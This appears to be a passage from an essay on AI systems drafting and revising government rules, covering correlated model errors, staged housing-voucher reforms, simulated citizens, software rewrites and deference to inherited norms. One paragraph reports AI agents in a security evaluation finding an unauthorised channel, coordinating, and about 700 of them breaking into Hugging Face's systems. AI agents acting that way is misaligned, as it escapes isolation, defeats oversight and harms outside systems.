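| Transportation Department drafts | Agency staff, then White House reviewers | One rule at a time, but many more of them | Staff checks, lawsuits, accidents |
| The Emirates' system | The government, with AI suggesting changes | Any connected federal or local law | Officials' review and the system's own monitoring |
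| Albania's AI minister | Diella, with the prime minister responsible | One tender at a time | Complaints from losing bidders, audits, prosecutions |
| Authority for superintelligent AI | The AI system, within limits that people set | Possibly many areas of life | Unclear, if people can't follow its reasoning |

### Housing vouchers at AI speed

Suppose HUD went beyond DOGE's tool and let an AI system revise the rules for housing vouchers every three months. Vouchers help poor tenants pay private landlords. The rules determine, for example, how much rent a voucher covers, which repairs a landlord must make, and how long a family may search for an apartment. Officials approve each revision before it applies nationwide.

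#### Many copies, few minds

HUD might ask a thousand copies of the model to review each revision and take comfort if they agree. By the reasoning of the jury theorem, agreement is strong evidence only if the reviewers judge independently, and copies of one model have the same training and the same blind spots. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of *ρ*, then averaging the estimates of *N* copies is only as accurate as averaging

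*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand copies are worth about two independent reviewers. Five different models whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are worth nearly three.

Ascher suggests asking a model the same question several times, since differences between its answers can reveal uncertainty and agreement gives more confidence. This helps catch errors that vary by chance from one answer to the next, but not errors the model makes every time. For example, if its training data contain mostly landlords' accounts of why inspections fail, every answer will start from those accounts.

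In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026), Törnberg proposes choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each assessment before the reviewers see one another's. But models from different companies may be less independent than they look. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared many language models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors, even when the models came from different companies.

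Keeping the copies apart may also be difficult. Törnberg recounts that in July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI security evaluation were supposed to work in isolation, but they found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and began to coordinate. About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face's systems to learn about the evaluation. If a housing department had asked these agents to vote, counting their votes as separate opinions would have badly misled it.

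#### Twenty changes at once

AI can draft a housing voucher rule in minutes, but a landlord still needs years to decide whether to build more flats. If a rule's effects take five years to appear and the rules change every three months, then at any given time the effects of about twenty changes have yet to appear.

| Effect of a change in the voucher rules | Illustrative time to appear | Overlapping changes, at one every three months |
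|---|---|---|
| Delays in inspections | 3 months | 1 |
| Evictions | 1 year | 4 |
| New flats for rent | 5 years | 20 |
| Children's earnings as adults | 20 years | 80 |

Overlapping effects are hard to separate because they build up gradually and at different speeds, and some changes alter the effects of others. If each effect arrived in full exactly five years after its cause, officials could match the two by date. As it is, if rents rise in the sixth year, any of the twenty rules could have contributed, as could interest rates and everything else that affects rents. The system will also have made nineteen further changes before the first has shown its full effect, perhaps on the assumption that the first was working.

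A policy's benefits can take many years to appear. Between 1994 and 1998 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development ran a lottery for housing vouchers in five cities, and some of the winning families got vouchers usable only in low-poverty areas. For years researchers found little effect on the parents' earnings. In 2016 the economists Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz reported that children who had moved before they were 13 earned about 31% more in their mid-twenties than comparable children whose families had not received vouchers. An AI system that revised its rules every quarter to raise family earnings would probably have dropped these vouchers long before anyone saw the benefit.

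The sensible response is to change different rules at different paces. An application form could change every month, because officials soon learn whether people can fill it in. For rules whose effects take longer to appear, the department could limit how many unevaluated changes are in force at once, however quickly the AI can draft more.

#### Nothing to compare with

Chetty, Hendren and Katz could separate the effect of the vouchers from everything else that happened over twenty years because the lottery had created a comparison group. Researchers can't isolate the effect of a revision this way if it applies everywhere on the same day, because there is no group to compare against.

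More than 3,000 local agencies run HUD's programmes, so the AI system could instead test its twenty changes in the same way as the smaller classes and new exams in 400 towns, by choosing a new random half of the agencies for each change. With about 1,500 agencies on each side of every comparison, officials could detect an effect as small as about a tenth of a standard deviation. They could separate the effects of the twenty changes even though these overlap in time, but they couldn't test every combination, and slow effects would still take just as long to appear.

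Such a design requires the government to withhold from half the country the rule its AI system ranks highest. The more confident officials are in the system, the harder this will be to defend. Variety can also disappear without an order from the central government. If fifty states each ask the same model to draft an eviction law, they may get nearly the same law, leaving little to learn from comparing them.

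### Compared to what?

Existing legislatures would also do badly on many of these tests. Their members vote on bills they haven't read, whips tell them how to vote, and they rarely check whether a law worked. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue that AI is a "death sentence" for civic institutions. According to a review in Jotwell, Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied that they compare real AI with an idealised picture of universities and courts. Someone who can't afford a lawyer has to choose between imperfect help from AI and no help.

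The best argument for using AI as a designer is that it could remove some of the ignorance from which Burke, Hayek and Popper argued. Failing to find a reason for a rule is good evidence that the rule has no use only if the search was thorough, and an AI system could read every hearing transcript, letter and court case about a housing rule. Reformers who follow Chesterton's advice to learn a rule's purpose before removing it would then be justified in removing far more rules than they can now, and they would also learn which ones to keep.

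AI could also test old rules continuously. A department might discover within a month that the condition that justified a 1974 inspection rule no longer exists, instead of finding out in a lawsuit thirty years later. AI could also watch for harm in every county and flag a bad rule while the harm was still small. Small reforms fail partly because nobody states the expected result, measures the outcome or withdraws what didn't work, and an AI system could routinely do the first two. Delay also harms people. If a thousand families a year lose their homes because of a bad rule, five thousand will lose them during a five-year study.

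This case seems right about finding reasons, at least where people wrote them down. It is weaker for customs that nobody designed, since there may be no written record of the reasons for them. Faster monitoring also does not help with effects that have not happened yet.

Hartzog and Silbey raise another worry that Perlman's comparison doesn't fully answer. They argue that institutions pass on expertise slowly, from person to person, and rely on moments of reflection and conflict when somebody can object. If AI drafts the rules, junior officials may never learn to write them, and then in twenty years nobody will be able to check the drafts. A department also notices some bad rules because a junior official is told to defend one at a meeting and finds that she can't. Paul Horwitz, who wrote the review in Jotwell, thinks institutions began to decline well before AI, which he compares to an accelerant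 poured over a house already on fire. If he is right, rejecting AI would not save them, but adopting it in a hurry would still be unwise.

### Trying laws on simulated people

The years it takes to see a law's results would matter less if governments could first test the law on simulated citizens. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had a language model answer questions as each of them. On a standard social survey, the model matched participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own when they retook the survey two weeks later.

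Results from 2025 were less impressive. Peng, Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of Americans from each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then put people and twins through 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. On average, the correlation between a person's answers and the twin's was only about 0.2, so the twins accounted for about 4% of the differences between people. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) used 20 datasets on human behaviour to test whether models could predict how groups of people would divide between possible answers. The best model scored about 41 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. Models were especially poor at predicting the answers of specific groups, such as the members of one religion. Larger models did better, so today's models may well score higher.

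For policy, group averages matter more than individuals, and errors about individuals can cancel out in an average. But one model simulates everyone, so the simulated people can share the same errors, and shared errors do not cancel. For example, the simulated tenants and landlords could all be a little too reasonable.

Even a mediocre simulation can be useful for screening. Suppose an AI system proposes 100 voucher designs, of which ten are good, and a simulation correctly classifies 80% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones. It will pass eight good designs and 18 bad ones. HUD then has 26 designs instead of 100 to try in real towns, and 31% of those are good, compared with 10% of the original set. Skipping the real trials would be reckless, since most of the designs that passed are still bad.

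Törnberg proposes a use of simulated populations that avoids most of these problems. He would test rules for AI agents on AI agents, by giving identical populations different rules and comparing how they behave. He warns that rules that work for people may not work for agents, because anyone can copy or replace an agent, so agents have less reason to behave well for the sake of their reputation. The subjects of his experiments would be the kind of agents the rules are meant to govern, not stand-ins for people. Researchers could also rerun an institution's history a hundred times, which is impossible with a human society. However, agents might behave differently in a test, and next year's agents might behave differently from this year's.

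### What software has and laws lack

AI has already carried out wholesale redesigns in software. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes how Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, moved from one programming language to another. One engineer supervising Claude replaced the old version's roughly 535,000 lines of code in 11 days.

The rewrite was reckless by Popper's standards, since it changed nearly everything at once. But programmers can check automatically whether the new code does what the old code did by running thousands of tests, and a failed test usually points to the faulty part within minutes. They can run the tests on a private machine before any user is affected, and they can go back to the old version if something goes wrong.

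Software tests are incomplete. Hyrum's law, a saying among engineers, holds that when a program has enough users, each thing it does will have somebody depending on it, whether or not its makers promised it. A rewritten program can therefore pass every test and still break something for a user who relied on an untested quirk. This is a small-scale version of the latent wisdom problem, except that the user can report the fault the same day.

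In *Society is Not Software*, Brad Littlejohn, a conservative writer on technology policy, argues that people in the technology industry wrongly treat society like software. He describes a senior official who wanted to let AI spread and pass laws only when particular harms appeared, and who considered this a form of Burkean humility. Littlejohn objects that people reorganise their lives around a new technology, so nobody can simply remove it later. For example, parents who have got used to reaching their children at any time of day now resist school phone bans. Companies that profit from a technology also gain the power to block laws that would repair the damage. Littlejohn would therefore put the burden of proof on the innovator.

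Society is harder to patch than software, and this argument applies at least as well to laws as to phones. Burke called government an experimental science and wanted reformers to watch the effect of each step, so it goes too far to say that learning by experiment is nearly the opposite of his view. He would have disliked running the experiment on everybody at once.

Some institutions have something like a test suite. A government that rewrites its tax software can run last year's returns through both the old and new versions and look into every household whose bill has changed. It can also replay a year of traffic through new signals, or past bids through a new procurement system. Ascher suggests similar checks on rulemaking, such as having a model summarise the comments on an old rule and comparing its summary with the agency's own.

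Rewriting a text without changing its effect is harder when the text is law rather than code. Between 1997 and 2010, a British project rewrote much of the country's tax law in plainer English while trying to leave its effect almost unchanged. Lawyers and accountants had to read and argue over the drafts, since no machine could check whether a judge would read a new sentence the same way as the old one. AI could make that job much faster and could try both versions on thousands of imagined disputes, but nobody could be certain of the result until real courts had used the new text.

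For sentencing, schooling or marriage law, there is no agreed list of outcomes to test. And every test mentioned so far, including Bun's, checks whether the new version behaves like the old one. This suits a translation, but a reform is meant to change how the law behaves, so a perfect match would mean that it had failed. Software tests can usefully show that a reform left alone what it was supposed to leave alone, but they can't show that the intended change was a good idea.

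### AI that defers to inherited norms

If nobody can test most institutions in advance, developers might build AI systems that are reluctant to overturn them. Anthropic has tried something like this with the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, which describes how they should behave and which the company uses in training. Under the constitution, Claude may reach novel or controversial conclusions when thinking a question through, but its actions should keep a very strong default towards conventional, expected behaviour. They should also keep to that default for basic norms that most people share, such as fairness, keeping promises, and opposition to lying, torture and exploitation. If a chain of reasoning seriously conflicts with these norms, Claude should suspect the reasoning, however convincing it looks.

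Anthropic's reasons for asking Claude to be cautious about changing society are largely epistemic. The constitution describes Claude as a newcomer to a large and complex world that it will often fail to understand. It asks Claude to be humble about how much it can see, to respect what it inherits and cannot replace, and not to casually remake or override it. Most of this resembles Burke's argument for tradition. But the constitution asks Claude to defer to widely shared norms, so the age of a rule counts for little. It also says that the aim is not merely to preserve the status quo, and it allows Claude to help people improve their institutions.

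Claude's constitution restrains Claude's own initiative more than it restrains governments. A model that never overrides an institution on its own initiative can still list 100,000 rules to repeal if an official lawfully asks it to. Ascher notes that language models tend to do as they are told and to tell users what they want to hear. So how much tradition survives may depend less on the model's caution than on whether the official's instructions make deletion the default.

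#### Reading preferences from the state of the world

An older idea was to have an AI system infer what people want to keep. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) developed this idea, reasoning that people have been acting in the world for a long time before a robot arrives, so the state of the world already contains information about their preferences.

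In their main example, a robot has to cross a room with a vase in the middle, and nobody has told it to leave the vase alone. The robot considers various things that the person who uses the room might care about. For each, it works out how the person would probably have acted until now, and how likely those actions were to leave the room as it is. Someone who didn't care about the vase would probably have knocked it over while taking the shortest route. The vase is intact, so the person probably walked around it on purpose, and the robot should do the same.

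Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot initially sees a 50% chance that the person cares about the vase. The vase has a 99% chance of being intact if she cares and a 10% chance if she doesn't. When the robot finds it intact, the chance that she cares rises to about 91%. But if the vase stands in a corner that nobody walks through, it would be intact either way, and the robot learns nothing about whether she cares.

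This applies the earlier reasoning about long survival to one person's preferences. The method worked in small simulated worlds, where the researchers gave the robot an accurate account of how the world works and a single person to observe. A society is the result of many people's actions, and some of them had much more power than others. A robot that arrived on a slave plantation and assumed that the plantation's state reflected everyone's preferences would conclude that the slaves wanted to be there. To avoid this mistake, it would have to know who had been free to change what.

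#### Does deference fix today's errors in place?

The main objection to deferential AI is that every society so far has shared some norms that later generations found appalling. A model trained in 1800 to respect what most people agreed on would have accepted many wrong norms and might have helped them last. If millions of people ask such a model for advice, it can discourage the few who would have objected. The next model then has fewer objections to learn from, which is the Burkean paradox on a larger scale.

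One reply is that a model can follow existing norms in how it acts and still argue against them, or help others do so. A model in 1800 could have helped an abolitionist write a pamphlet, find evidence and answer the planters' economists. Anthropic takes this view, and hopes that where Claude comes to see further than people do, it will persuade them through legitimate argument. This answers much of the objection, provided that the model argues against a common norm as ably as it argues for it. Outsiders can test this by asking it for both arguments.

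A drawback is that the same model would probably have refused to help hide a runaway slave, because that broke the law and went against its owner's instructions. People who broke such laws were right to do so, and some of the progress that followed depended on them.

An AI model with a strong default against acting on its own moral discoveries will sometimes fail to act on a correct one. The case for accepting this rests on the harm the model could do when it is wrong. One person who follows an unusual moral argument to a bad conclusion does limited harm, and her neighbours can stop her. Anthropic points out in its constitution that copies of a model share the same weights, so their choices are highly correlated and their consistent mistakes compound. A model that acted on its own moral discoveries would act on the false ones everywhere at once, and today nobody can reliably tell in advance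 which those are. If researchers learned to do so, the argument for such a strong default would weaken. Anthropic presents parts of its approach as suited to the present period.

The remaining reply is that developers can retrain a model, which nobody could do with the planters. Anthropic expects to revise its constitution. This makes today's norms less permanent, but it gives a great deal of influence to whoever revises them, currently a company. Voters can remove a legislature that keeps a bad law, but they have no comparable way to change the norms a private company trains into its model, although they could pass laws about it.
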